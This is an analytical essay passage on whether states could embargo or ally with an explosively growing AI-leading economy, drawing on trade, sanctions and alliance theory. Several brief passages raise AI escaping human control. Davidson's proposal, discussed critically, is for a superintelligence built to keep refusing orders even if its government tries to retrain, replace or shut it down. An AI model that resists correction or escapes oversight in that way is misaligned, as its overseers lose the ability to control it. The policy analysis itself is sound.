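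An embargo has this cost only if the leader would otherwise have shared its technology. If not, the state would have grown at 3% either way. The leader's companies would want to sell the technology abroad, and American policy currently favours that, but Davidson argues that a leader set on outgrowing everyone would have to stop them. The leader could also rent out AI and robots while keeping the know-how at home. Its customers would still grow faster, but only for as long as the leader allowed it, and how the two sides would split the gains is a separate question.

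A government would have to decide on an embargo without knowing how much the leader would share. Suppose it sees only a one-in-four chance that the leader would share enough for 15% annual growth, and expects 3% otherwise, including under an embargo. Its expected output after five years would still be about 16% lower with an embargo than without one, roughly three times the loss that Irwin found for 1808.

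The choice is harder because the leader has the most reason to share before it passes half of world output, which is also when an embargo has the best chance of working. So although states that impose an embargo early lose the least trade, they may give up the most growth.

The rival great power would probably lose the least growth by imposing an embargo. If the United States became the leader, it would hardly share its best AI with China, so China would give up little. Germany or Japan could expect far more from the United States, so they would lose more by joining an embargo.

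### Who would fight the embargo

A national loss of 2% is not spread evenly. Hassan suggests that the gas cut-off may have been a major shock for BASF but not for the German economy as a whole. BASF's chief executive, Martin Brudermüller, however, saw a threat to the whole economy in March 2022, when he asked an interviewer, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?"

Firms that export to the target country have a strong reason to resist an embargo. They know roughly what they would lose, and they already have people who lobby ministers. The benefit of an embargo is spread across the whole population and may not appear for years, so few people will campaign for it as hard as the exporters campaign against it.

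German ministers sought advice from the companies that relied most on Russian gas. Union leaders, worried about jobs, backed the companies. Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed the economists' use of mathematical models as irresponsible, and Germany kept buying Russian gas. Moll and colleagues argue that the studies that forecast very large losses mattered even if nobody quite believed them, because they made the range of estimates so wide that politicians could ignore all the studies. Jörg Kukies, who ran the economics division in the chancellor's office, said that nobody could ever determine whether the loss would be 2% or 10%.

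Moll and his co-authors lost that argument, so they have a motive to blame lobbying. They concede that executives may have been sincere, because a single plant often has no replacement for gas even when the country as a whole can adapt. Yet BASF said as early as that March that its largest site could keep running on half its normal gas. For an embargo on the leader, reasonable estimates of the cost would span a far wider range than 2 to 10%, giving lobbyists even more room to argue for high figures.

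Voters in a democracy can also turn against an embargo once they feel its effects. The House of Representatives backed the American embargo by 82 votes to 45 in December 1807, and 14 months later voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. Members from New England, where the merchants and shipowners were, went from 19–15 in favour to 28–1 against. Southern members split 18–18, although the South grew most of the export crops and so had as much reason to be angry. Irwin mentions some possible reasons for the split: Southern crops didn't spoil in storage, the authorities had suspended the bankruptcy laws, and Southerners particularly hated Britain. Relief for those an embargo hurts and hostility to its target may both help it last longer.

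Governments can also avoid a dispute by banning less trade. The 2014 sanctions largely spared Russia's gas industry and exempted some consumer goods for humanitarian reasons. Chowdhry and colleagues estimate that the sanctions cost Russia 1.4% of its real income, whereas a full embargo by the same states would have cost it 8.8%. An embargo on the leader might shrink in the same way, with each country asking to exempt the trade that matters most to it.

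The largest cost, forgone growth, might draw the least lobbying, because much of that growth would have gone to firms that don't exist yet. Early opposition would come from companies that sell to the leading country, such as ASML, and from those that already rely on its AI. The second group could include much of the economy if the embargo covered AI services. Opposition would then grow if voters could see countries outside the embargo getting rich.

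### When survival is at stake

States sometimes accept losses much larger than any of these. At the height of the Second World War, Britain spent around half of its national income on the war. If other countries believed that the leading country's growth threatened their existence, a loss of 5% might not deter them, and perhaps 40% wouldn't either.

Russia's neighbours are some evidence that threatened states will pay more than others. They had more to fear from Russia than most of the coalition did, and they joined the 2014 sanctions even though they paid the most. But these sanctions were partial and cost the average member about an eighth of 1% of its income, so they don't show whether threatened states would pay anything like 42%. Germany in 2022 points the other way. With a major war two borders away, the government still refused a step that Bachmann and his co-authors expected to cost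 3% at most, although few Germans thought their own country's survival was in question.

A growing economy is a less obvious threat than an army. Britain was being bombed in 1940, whereas the fast-growing country might be offering other states cheap robots and medicines. Their governments would have to accept economic losses now to avoid a danger several years away, based on growth forecasts that most economists reject.

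Even a government that cared only about survival might refuse to impose an embargo, because a country 42% poorer than it could have been has less to spend on defence. For such a government, an embargo makes sense only if it sets the leading country back more than the country imposing it, which it didn't always do in the earlier worked example.

The survival argument is most convincing for the rival great power, which has the most to fear and the least growth to lose. South Korea or Brazil would have less to fear and would give up more growth, so fear alone probably wouldn't persuade them to join the embargo.

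## Why states might side with the fastest-growing economy instead

A government that refuses to join an embargo could also side with the fast-growing country by selling it chips, hosting its data centres and supporting its foreign policy, in the hope of sharing in the growth. Scholars of international relations call this bandwagoning, which means aligning with a strong or threatening state for safety or for gain. Joining with others against such a state, for example through an embargo, is called balancing.

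### What the theories predict

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in his influential *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states balance against power. No world government protects them, so they can't rely on a dominant state to leave them alone. If Waltz was right, explosive growth would be enough to unite other states against the fastest-growing country, even if that country had threatened nobody.

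Stephen Walt agreed that states usually balance, but argued that they balance against threats. In his theory, how threatening a state is depends on its power, its distance from others, its ability to attack and how aggressive it seems. His *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), a study of Iran and other states in Southwest Asia, found that power alone predicts alliances poorly. Explosive growth would make any leading country more powerful and, before long, better armed. But the United States is an ocean away from most of the states that could join an embargo, while China has land borders with 14 countries and claims Taiwan. Walt's theory therefore predicts more balancing against a leading China than against a leading United States.

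Both theories treat alliances as a search for safety. Schweller (1994) objected to that in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, arguing that states balance to keep what they have but usually bandwagon to get something they want, and may do so even when nobody is threatening them. Brazil or Indonesia might back the leader simply because it offered cheap robots and fast growth.

Walt had already studied superpower aid to the Middle East during the Cold War and found little support for the idea that material rewards win allies. That counts against Schweller, but not strongly in this case, because a leading economy that could raise a partner's growth from 3% to 15% a year would be offering far more than any Cold War aid programme did.

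William Wohlforth, writing about American dominance after the Cold War, expected little balancing once one state is far ahead, because no coalition could hope to win. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, reconciles this with Waltz's view by dividing a state's rise into stages. At first, growing power makes the state safer by attracting allies and deterring enemies. After a certain point, its allies start to fear its control more than their enemies, and some change sides. If it keeps growing, it may pass what Fiammenghi calls the absolute security threshold, beyond which no coalition could defeat it and the others give up and bandwagon.

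The stage at which balancing makes sense could be very short if an economy grows explosively. In the earlier worked example, the leader went from a quarter of world output to half in about 3.2 years. Fiammenghi accepts that balancing fails if a state rises too quickly for the others to organise. An embargo would already be much weaker by the time the leader reached half of world output, although that share isn't a military threshold, especially when other states have nuclear weapons.

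### What states did in the past

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues looked beyond it in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), with eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. Rome came to dominate the Mediterranean, and the state of Qin conquered all of its Chinese rivals. States that might have stopped a rising power often left the fighting to others or couldn't agree on which state was the main threat. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a review of four books on the subject, also concluded that the stronger versions of the theory don't fit the evidence.

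In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that over the last five centuries, European states often formed coalitions against the strongest state on the continent, but did so much less against the leading sea power. When sea power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller, and states formed more and larger alliances with it than against it.

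This suggests that a leading United States would face less balancing than a leading China, as Walt's theory also predicts. But Levy and Thompson attribute their result to sea powers caring more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. An automated economy would need foreign customers less, so other states would have less reason to trust it. The prediction for China is uncertain too. David Kang, one of Wohlforth's co-authors, has argued that China's neighbours mostly accepted its dominance for centuries. None of the leading powers in these studies grew at close to 30% a year.

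Counting how many states take each side can also mislead. Fiammenghi points out that many states, including Denmark and Saxony, sided with Napoleon, but that this mattered little because Austria, Britain and Russia were strong enough to endanger France without them. Similarly, the Netherlands could do more to slow the leader than dozens of countries that make nothing it needs.

### Who would capture the gains from AI

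Davidson argues in a 2026 post for Forethought that countries could profit greatly from bandwagoning with the fastest-growing economy, even if they have no frontier AI of their own. AI needs experienced staff, suppliers and trusted brands as well as factories and manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States. Companies that invent general-purpose technologies also often keep only a small part of the value they create.

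Other countries will gain much only if AI companies fail to capture most of the surplus (the value created beyond the cost of production) and most of that surplus arises outside the leader's borders. Competition between AI companies makes the first condition more likely. Suppose AI could add €100 million a year to a German factory's earnings and cost €10 million to supply. If several companies offered equally good systems, they would bid the price down towards €10 million and the factory would keep nearly €90 million, whereas a single seller could charge almost €100 million.

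Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, expect something close to the competitive case. They argue that AI labs face customers who can switch provider instantly and suppliers who each have a monopoly. The surplus would then go to the businesses that use AI and those that make the hardware, rather than to the labs. The Netherlands and Taiwan would benefit especially, so the states most able to hurt the leader would also gain a lot by supplying it.

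Kokotajlo doubted this when Davidson made a similar argument in 2025. He thought there might not be many competing AI companies, and that superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate and keep most of the surplus unless very strong regulation stopped them. He compared the situation to the world in 1500, when most raw materials and workers were outside Europe. Several European countries and companies competed for them, but American, African and Asian states didn't end up with most of the gains. Kokotajlo also expected the leading company to keep its best AI for itself and sell only the second-best.

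Davidson replied that if American companies built robots in Germany, the output would count as German GDP and the German government could tax it. Kokotajlo agreed that this would give other countries a substantial share if the leading country let them collect the tax. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* is more pessimistic, arguing that the 193 countries with no frontier AI developer to tax or regulate face the greatest risks to their prosperity and security.

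The comparison with colonialism is partly about force, because European states used their better ships and guns to set the terms of trade. It therefore applies best to a leader that already has overwhelming military power, and Davidson accepted that military pressure could help a leader take more of the gains. Davidson's argument looks stronger before the leader has that power, while several companies sell similar AI. Governments would also have to choose between an embargo and siding with the leader during this earlier period.

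Even a small share of the gains could make siding with the leader worthwhile. The state in the earlier example would double its output in five years with the leader's technology but grow by only 16% without it. If the leader took four-fifths of the difference, the state would still have 1.33 times its present income, about 15% more than under an embargo. Its people would be richer, but its economy would keep shrinking relative to the leader's. A government that cared mostly about living standards would side with the leader, but one that feared domination might not.

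### Davidson's plan for middle powers

Davidson's 2026 post is mainly advice to democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU countries. Davidson assumes that the United States will probably develop superintelligence first, though China might, and that the United States needs allies to be sure of winning. He thinks these democracies should help the United States and insist on access to frontier AI and other new technology, including military technology, in return. Their companies should get AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces should get access comparable to the American military's.

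They could make it costly for the United States to cut them off. If they hosted secure data centres for American AI companies, or bought large stakes in those companies, the companies would have a reason to resist any order to stop serving these countries. Heavy use of American AI would have a similar effect, since the companies would lose more revenue by leaving. Davidson also wants these countries to build factories, robots and chips, which AI makes more valuable.

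All of this depends on what other states could do if the United States refused. Davidson proposes that they turn to China, the only other source of frontier AI, and sell chips and chipmaking equipment there instead. They would therefore side with the United States but keep an embargo as a fallback. Davidson admits that most politicians would not come close to considering this now, but thinks that might change as governments learn what powerful AI can do.

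Schweller uses an old term, "kingmaker", for a state that can tip the balance between two rivals and supports whichever offers it more. On Davidson's figures, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 25% of world output, as much as the United States. The United States has about half of world output with these partners, while China would have about 45% if they sided with it instead.

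However, if American AI pulled far ahead, China's would be a poor substitute, and the threat to switch would lose much of its force. Taiwan also can't credibly threaten to side with a government that claims its territory, and Japan would find it nearly as hard. The Netherlands could make that threat more plausibly, but it relies on the United States for much of its defence.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns against threatening to withhold supplies. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool some of their AI resources while continuing to work with the United States. It argues that using their lithography machines and memory chips to apply pressure would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Even a cautious joint effort might lead Washington to put conditions on chip sales or use security ties to discourage members. Davidson could reply that suppliers have nothing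 to bargain with if they promise never to cut off supplies.

Because this leverage might run out, the plan's second stage is for middle powers to demand, while they still have some influence, that American superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The middle powers would fall far behind economically, but their citizens could still be rich and free. The United States would give up only the ability to conquer its allies, which Davidson doesn't think it wants.

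Such a promise would be hard to make binding. The AI would have to keep refusing even if the government tried to retrain it, replace it or bomb its data centres, so the United States would have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently. Davidson admits that this might seem insane to Americans. Besides checking the training run, inspectors would have to judge whether people and other AI systems together could overpower the AI, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

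### The Vassal's Wager

A state could also side with a superpower without demanding much in return. Amadori and co-authors call this the "Vassal's Wager," in which a middle power allies itself with the United States or China and hopes its patron wins the race to superintelligence. For the wager to succeed, the patron must also keep control of the AI and avoid a devastating war with its rival. If each of these three outcomes had an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, all three would happen only about half the time.

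A lost war or an AI that escaped control would also hurt neutral countries, so those two dangers aren't really reasons to stay neutral. Even if the wager succeeded, the patron would have superintelligence, and the middle power could do nothing if the patron broke its promises or violated the middle power's sovereignty. A neutral country would be equally helpless, though. An embargo differs from both choices because, if enough states joined early, it might stop anyone from becoming that dominant.

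Some states have still found alignment attractive. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates, which became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build AI data centres. The Emirates gave up the aim of full technological independence and used their money and energy to get access to advanced American models. Chatham House calls them a valued partner, not a vassal, but also describes alignment as a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. It advises governments to put the terms in writing and keep enough technical skill at home to leave the arrangement. Neither precaution would help much against a patron with superintelligence, though both could be useful before then.

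Leaders may also have personal reasons to align. Deborah Larson, whose work Schweller reviews, argued that a weak government can side with a stronger state to get economic help and undermine its opponents at home. Such a government might align even if its country would be safer not doing so, because it could fall long before the stronger state became a danger.

### A frontier model of their own

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has proposed that middle powers could avoid depending on either superpower by building a competitive frontier model together. Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that a group of democracies, perhaps the European countries, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, could do this for about $500 billion over four years. Every six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion to the cost.

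The countries could afford the $125 billion a year this would take. Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI. But governments have been willing to spend far less. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, backed by at most €10 billion of public money. Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would gladly pay for a speculative project with no clear customers.

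The project would also need American help. Leicht estimates it would take about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. For comparison, Noetra, a Japanese AI venture backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 of a newer Nvidia chip. The researchers would also need American coding agents, at least at the start. Washington could withhold both, or retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence with Europe. Leicht concludes that the project is the only way for these countries to be certain of keeping access to frontier AI, but that it probably won't happen.

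Leicht would rather middle powers made themselves useful to the American supply chain, for example through advanced manufacturing and data centres. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, add that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. This would make them richer but also more dependent on the leading country.

A joint model would make an embargo on the United States much easier to sustain, because the states that owned it would lose much less growth by going without American AI. The American government might try to stop the project for that reason alone.

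### How states have aligned so far

How much freedom other countries have depends partly on the superpowers' aims. Leicht (2025), in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, considers whether they will guard their best AI like a weapon or sell it like oil. If they guard it, middle powers have to pick a patron and prove that they can keep its secrets. If both sell freely, a country with something to trade can deal with both, as India has often tried to do. The United States could also restrict its AI while China sells slightly weaker systems cheaply.

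In 2026 the United States and China were each recruiting countries into AI groups. The American group, Pax Silica, aims to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to chips and models. Brookings reports that it had 24 signatories by September, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June, although France had at first opposed the idea and an American order earlier that month had cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed Pax Silica.

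The American government may not tolerate that for long. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. According to Brookings, the draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment that signatories can't combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft doesn't name China, so the wording might also cover a joint project by middle powers like the one Leicht describes. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

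These memberships are some evidence that states prefer to align with a superpower, and Brookings calls joining an American framework the default for countries that haven't built their own. But signing a declaration requires little of a government, and neither the American nor the Chinese economy is growing explosively yet. Many governments may also have joined Pax Silica because they worry about Chinese control of minerals, in which case they were balancing against China as much as bandwagoning with the United States. Membership in Pax Silica is better evidence of whom they would help embargo today than of what they would do if the United States began to outgrow everyone.

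### What could turn them against the leader

Several things make a state threatening in Walt's theory, and the leader could most easily change how aggressive it looks. Demanding another country's territory would probably make it look most aggressive. Nazi Germany is the standard example. Critics say that the democracies should have balanced against Hitler much sooner. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were unclear until the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939, when Germany occupied what was left of the Czech lands. Schweller agrees with Walt. Governments that waited as long for proof of an explosively growing country's intentions might find that its economy had doubled in the meantime.

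Small or ambiguous threats may not be enough to turn other states against the fastest-growing economy. President Trump has said repeatedly that the United States should own Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, yet the EU still joined the US-led Pax Silica. China's claims in the South China Sea and its pressure on Taiwan have had more effect, pushing Japan and the Philippines closer to the United States, which was already their ally.

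The leading country could turn other states against it by refusing to share its AI, even if it never threatened force. If it permanently cut off their access, they would have much less to lose by cutting off its supplies and more reason to fear what it planned to do with its AI. A brief interruption like the one in June 2026 warns states that they could lose access, but it changes their incentives much less.

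A leader could therefore try to avoid an embargo by continuing to sell AI on generous terms. Fiammenghi suggests that dominant states may prevent balancing against them by giving benefits to potential opponents. But a leader determined to outgrow other states would eventually have to stop sharing. It would do best to share until it no longer needed their machines and materials, then cut them off. Other governments might foresee this, but each year of growth would give them another reason to delay acting.

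## Forming a coalition and stopping members from leaving

Even if enough governments decide that an embargo on the leader would be worth its cost, each would still prefer the others to bear that cost, because slowing the leader helps every state that fears it, including those that keep trading. An embargo that would benefit all its members can therefore fail.

### Ten suppliers

Members of an embargo have an incentive to leave it, much as members of a cartel have an incentive to cheat. Cartel members agree to sell less so that the price rises, but the higher price gives each of them a reason to sell more than its share. In an embargo, once most suppliers have stopped selling, the embargoed country will pay a lot to anyone who still sells.

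In a simple example, ten equal suppliers sell something the leader needs, and an embargo works only if at least eight of them join. Success is worth 5 to every supplier, including any that stay out. Joining costs a supplier 2 in lost sales.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joined would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
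| 9 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

With ten members, any one gains by leaving, because the other nine keep the embargo going and the leaver gets the full 5. The same is true with nine. With exactly eight, one departure ends the embargo, so a member that left would get nothing instead of 3, and all eight stay.

Cartel theorists call an agreement stable if its members are better off than with no agreement, no member can gain by leaving, and no outsider can gain by joining (VoxEU, *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*). The coalition of eight meets all three conditions. But having no embargo is also stable, because a supplier that joined alone would lose 2 and change nothing. Treaties often avoid this problem with a clause that keeps them from taking effect until enough states have ratified, so that signing early carries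 no risk.

The coalition of eight is still easy to break up, because any member will leave for slightly more than 3, even though the eight together gain 24 from the embargo. Starting with ten members wouldn't help, since two would leave without being paid and the leader could then pay a third member to leave.

### Buying members out one at a time

The price is so low because a member that accepts the leader's offer ignores what the others lose. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies one party that makes separate public offers to many others, where each deal affects everyone else. The outcome can be bad for the group as a whole, because each deal changes what the remaining members would get by refusing. In the example, the leader would break the embargo even if trade were worth only 4 to it, and this would cost the ten suppliers 34.

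Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, study a group whose members each do better on their own when more of the others are also independent. The first members to sign a contract get good terms, and the later ones get little more than the worst they could have got by refusing. The suppliers are in a similar position. Once one has left, the other seven each lose 2 by continuing the embargo and gain nothing, so they will go back to trading even if the leader offers them no reward. The first to leave gets the best deal, so a member that expects the embargo to collapse has a reason to leave quickly.

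Genicot and Ray also find that the group can sometimes hold out for a while, and for longer if its members are more patient, but that it eventually gives in. This is less of a problem for an embargo, because if the leader needs one to five years to replace an input, the coalition has to last only that long.

Members could pay each other to stay in the coalition. If the leader offered one of the eight members 4 to leave, the other seven would each stand to lose 3, so together they could offer it up to 21 to stay. The leader would then have to pay more than 24 to break the embargo. Julian Hinz, one of Chowdhry's co-authors, similarly suggests in a press release from idw, a German science news service, that sanctions coalitions could last longer if members with low costs paid members with high costs. But each member would want the others to pay, and each would have a reason to pretend that it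 was about to leave.

### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

Real embargoes may not have a sharp threshold. If each state that joins slows the leader a little more, no single departure ends the embargo, and members have less reason to stay. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, analysed this kind of problem for treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In Barrett's model, z countries cooperate and the payoffs are:

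Outsider: b × z

Member: d × z − c

Here c is the cost of taking part, b is how much each participant adds to an outsider's payoff, and d is how much each participant adds to a member's payoff. All N countries can sustain full cooperation only if N is no larger than (b + c)/d.

In another version of the ten-supplier example, each supplier that joins adds 1 to everybody's payoff, including its own, but loses 2. If all ten joined, each would get 8. The formula gives a limit of (1 + 2)/1 = 3, which is also the size of the largest coalition that holds together. With four members, each gets 2, but one that left would get 3, because the other three would still gain by continuing the embargo. With three members, each gets 1. If one left, the other two would gain nothing by continuing, so the embargo would end and the leaver would get nothing.

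The ten could try to stop members from leaving by threatening to end the whole embargo if anyone did. But if one left, the other nine would still get 7 each by continuing and nothing by carrying out the threat. The leaver could predict that they would agree to continue. Barrett's argument depends on this step. A punishment deters only if the states that have to impose it would still want to after renegotiating, and in a larger group they have more to lose by imposing it.

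This means that large coalitions hold together only when they achieve little. With b and d at 1 and c at 149, up to 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only 1. With b and d at 3 and c at 4, each extra participant helps the others much more, but at most two countries can sustain it. An earlier paper, Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion about environmental treaties.

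This result doesn't apply to the embargo that needed eight suppliers, because every member can see that leaving would end the embargo. Governments could try to create the same situation by choosing an input for which they know roughly how many suppliers they need. This would be harder with a general embargo, where Germany, for example, might reasonably think its own trade made little difference.

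Coalition members could also punish states that stay out. According to Barrett, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harming the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade between members and non-members. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such restrictions. An embargo coalition could likewise restrict trade with any state that kept supplying the leader.

Suppose this punishment reduced a leaver's payoff by 3 in the first version of the example. All ten suppliers would then join and stay, because leaving would yield 5 − 3 = 2, while staying yields 3. To break the embargo, the leader would have to pay three suppliers to leave: just over 1 each for the first two and just over 6 for the third, or about 8 in total. That assumes the others would still punish the third leaver, although they would have little reason to once the embargo had failed. If they didn't,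 the total would be about 5. The punishment therefore helps keep suppliers in the embargo, but doesn't make it expensive for the leader to break.

### When one supplier is enough

Free riding disappears if a single supplier controls something the leader can't do without. That supplier can't rely on others to impose the embargo, because its decision determines whether there is one. With the original numbers, it gets 3 by refusing to sell and nothing by selling, whatever the other nine do.

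The leader can still buy off a sole supplier for slightly more than 3, and it has only one government to pay or threaten, as the United States did when it pressed the Netherlands over sales to China. A sole supplier would probably also lose more business than one supplier among ten. If refusing to sell cost it 6 instead of 2, it would end up 1 worse off, even though the other nine would gain 45 between them. They could easily cover its loss, but they would have to agree on who pays, and each could free ride by leaving the payment to the others.

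The number of supplier countries that must join an embargo depends on the product. The Netherlands alone could stop the sale of new EUV machines. But AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Stopping memory sales would therefore take both South Korea and the United States. This could hurt China badly if it were in the lead, but if the United States were in the lead, it would still have Micron.

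The leader needs many inputs at once, so any sole supplier could hold it back by refusing to sell. To be safe, the leader would have to win over all of them. But each supplier could hope that another would refuse and take the punishment.

### What has held sanctions coalitions together

Coalitions that impose sanctions have had similar trouble. For years, statistical studies found that sanctions succeeded no more often when more states cooperated, and in some studies less often. The political scientist Daniel Drezner tested two explanations. A coalition might find it harder than a single state to agree on a deal with the target, or its members might agree on sanctions and then resume trading with the target. His results supported the second explanation. Coalitions without the support of an international organisation tended to weaken after agreeing on sanctions, as governments gave in to pressure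 at home.

Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan later used a larger set of cases, including threats of sanctions, and found that multilateral sanctions did succeed more often than unilateral ones. The disagreement matters less here because these studies mostly count a success when the target changes its policy, while an embargo on the leading country could succeed by delaying it, without any concession. Drezner's finding about backsliding is more useful for assessing an embargo meant to delay.

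Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examines how the state that organises sanctions gets others to join. Martin tested her theory against 99 cases since 1945, then against four case studies that included high-technology sanctions on the Soviet Union. According to Diebold's summary of the book, the organiser has to convince others that it is committed, and it does this best by involving international institutions and being willing to bear heavy costs itself. A state that is visibly losing money is less likely to abandon its partners by making a separate deal.

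An embargo on the United States or China would struggle to get institutional support. Both have a veto in the UN Security Council, so the Council could not order an embargo on either. The embargoing states would have to build their own organisation or use a smaller one, such as the EU. If China were the target, the embargo would at least have an experienced organiser, since the United States belonged to the coalitions against both Iran and Russia. If the United States were the target, the natural organiser would be China, and Japan or Germany might doubt that China would accept heavy losses on their behalf.

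Chowdhry and colleagues estimate that acting together raised the target's losses by about 20% for Iran and 12% for Russia, compared with the same states acting alone. Even so, the coalitions inflicted only 39% of the loss on Iran, and 58% on Russia, that the same sanctions would have caused if every country had imposed them. If China had joined, Iran's loss would have been nearly 75% larger and Russia's about 22% larger, at little cost to China. These estimates depend heavily on the model. Chowdhry and colleagues cite another study in which China's participation barely added to Russia's losses and cost China and its partners much more.

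Countries outside a coalition can also replace the trade that its members give up. Bryan Early analysed 96 episodes of American sanctions and, according to Chowdhry and colleagues, found that third countries cooperated when the sanctions cost them little and traded with the target when cooperating would have cost them a lot. This behaviour would weaken an embargo on an explosively growing economy, because joining could mean giving up years of fast growth. The profits from staying out would also rise as more competitors joined the embargo.

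### An agreement among middle powers

In 2025, Amadori and co-authors proposed an alternative to the Vassal's Wager: an international agreement that would let middle powers act together to stop any country, including superpowers, from developing superintelligence. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction or give one country permanent control over the others. Their proposal is the most detailed plan available for the kind of coalition that an embargo on the leader would need.

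The agreement would come into force once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world output and world population. Amadori and co-authors think this is enough to put real pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without a superpower joining. Until then, signatories could show each other they were willing to take part without taking on the full burden or immediately provoking the countries they hoped to restrain.

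The population test is harder to meet than it looks, because the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia have about a quarter of world output but less than a tenth of the world's people. To meet it, they would need India to join, or about four countries the size of Indonesia. Neither test measures control of chokepoints, so the agreement could come into force without the Netherlands or Taiwan and have little control over the supply of chips. If it took effect with fewer members than it needed to work, those members would be like the seven suppliers in the example, and each would give up 2 and get nothing in return until another member joined.

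Members would begin by restricting exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Amadori and co-authors compare this to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This approach also resembles the trade restrictions that Barrett credits for the Montreal Protocol's success, because countries that stay out lose more as the coalition grows.

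The agreement would also set red lines for AI research in advance, each with a matching response. As a country's research became more dangerous, members would tighten export controls, then add targeted sanctions, then impose a broad embargo, and finally end all economic ties with it. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

If members fixed their responses in advance, they would all act at the same time, so none would have to go first, and they would not have to negotiate a new ban while the leader's economy doubled. But these red lines concern AI research. A country could grow explosively for years without crossing any of them, by building robots and data centres to run AI that it already had. An embargo meant to slow growth would need its own trigger, and governments would probably find it harder to agree on what level of growth is a threat than on which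 experiments are dangerous.

Members would also share the cost of any retaliation. In the example of eight suppliers, suppose the leader punished one member with tariffs that cost it 8. Without sharing, that member would end up with 3 − 8 = −5 and would leave. If all eight split the cost, each would lose 1 and still gain 2 from the embargo. Some kinds of retaliation are much harder to share. If the United States threatened to stop defending Japan, the other members could send Japan money but couldn't replace the American navy.

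Amadori and co-authors expect that a large enough coalition would change the superpowers' incentives. Either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and whichever stayed out would face nearly the whole world. An embargo on the leader would attract its rival for the same reason. The rival's interest is an advantage for a middle power but also a risk, because the coalition might help the rival win.

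### The objections, and the replies

A critic of the proposal pointed out in an online discussion that the United States has many ways to press the coalition's members one at a time and could make leaving early attractive. China has its own methods. The coalition has the same weakness as the eight suppliers, except that the leader can use threats as well as payments. The leader can also tempt a single country with access to its best AI, as the United States did with the United Arab Emirates.

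A co-author of the proposal called this a good point, admitted that the first version hadn't dealt with it, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Those could work, but only if the other members would impose them on a country like South Korea, whose memory chips they need. By Barrett's reasoning, they might prefer to forgive it.

The reply relied more on conviction. A government will be very hard to bribe if it believes that superintelligence will probably either kill its people or leave its state under the permanent control of the United States or China. In the example, this belief raises the value of success. If success were worth 50 to each supplier instead of 5, the leader would have to pay more than 48 to win one over, sixteen times as much as before. Few governments seem to hold that belief yet. According to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Britain,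 South Korea and Japan may prefer their separate deals with the United States to even a joint project to build a frontier model, which would provoke Washington much less than an embargo would.

The critic also objected that American or Chinese leaders would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. The author called this reasonable and said the agreement included harsher measures for that reason. Economic pressure could still slow a superpower's AI programme and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. The proposal concedes that complete economic isolation may not be enough once a superpower believes it is close to superintelligence.

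This objection is strong against an embargo meant to change the leader's mind, but weaker against one that cuts off something the leader needs. A leader willing to endure any hardship still can't make advanced chips without the necessary machines. For a coalition that controls chokepoints, the leader's determination matters mainly because a more determined leader would try harder to replace them and put more pressure on the states that control them.

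### MIRI's coalition of the leading powers

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China found the coalition and bring in all other countries. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. They would ban the largest AI training runs, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and inspect each other's AI chips.

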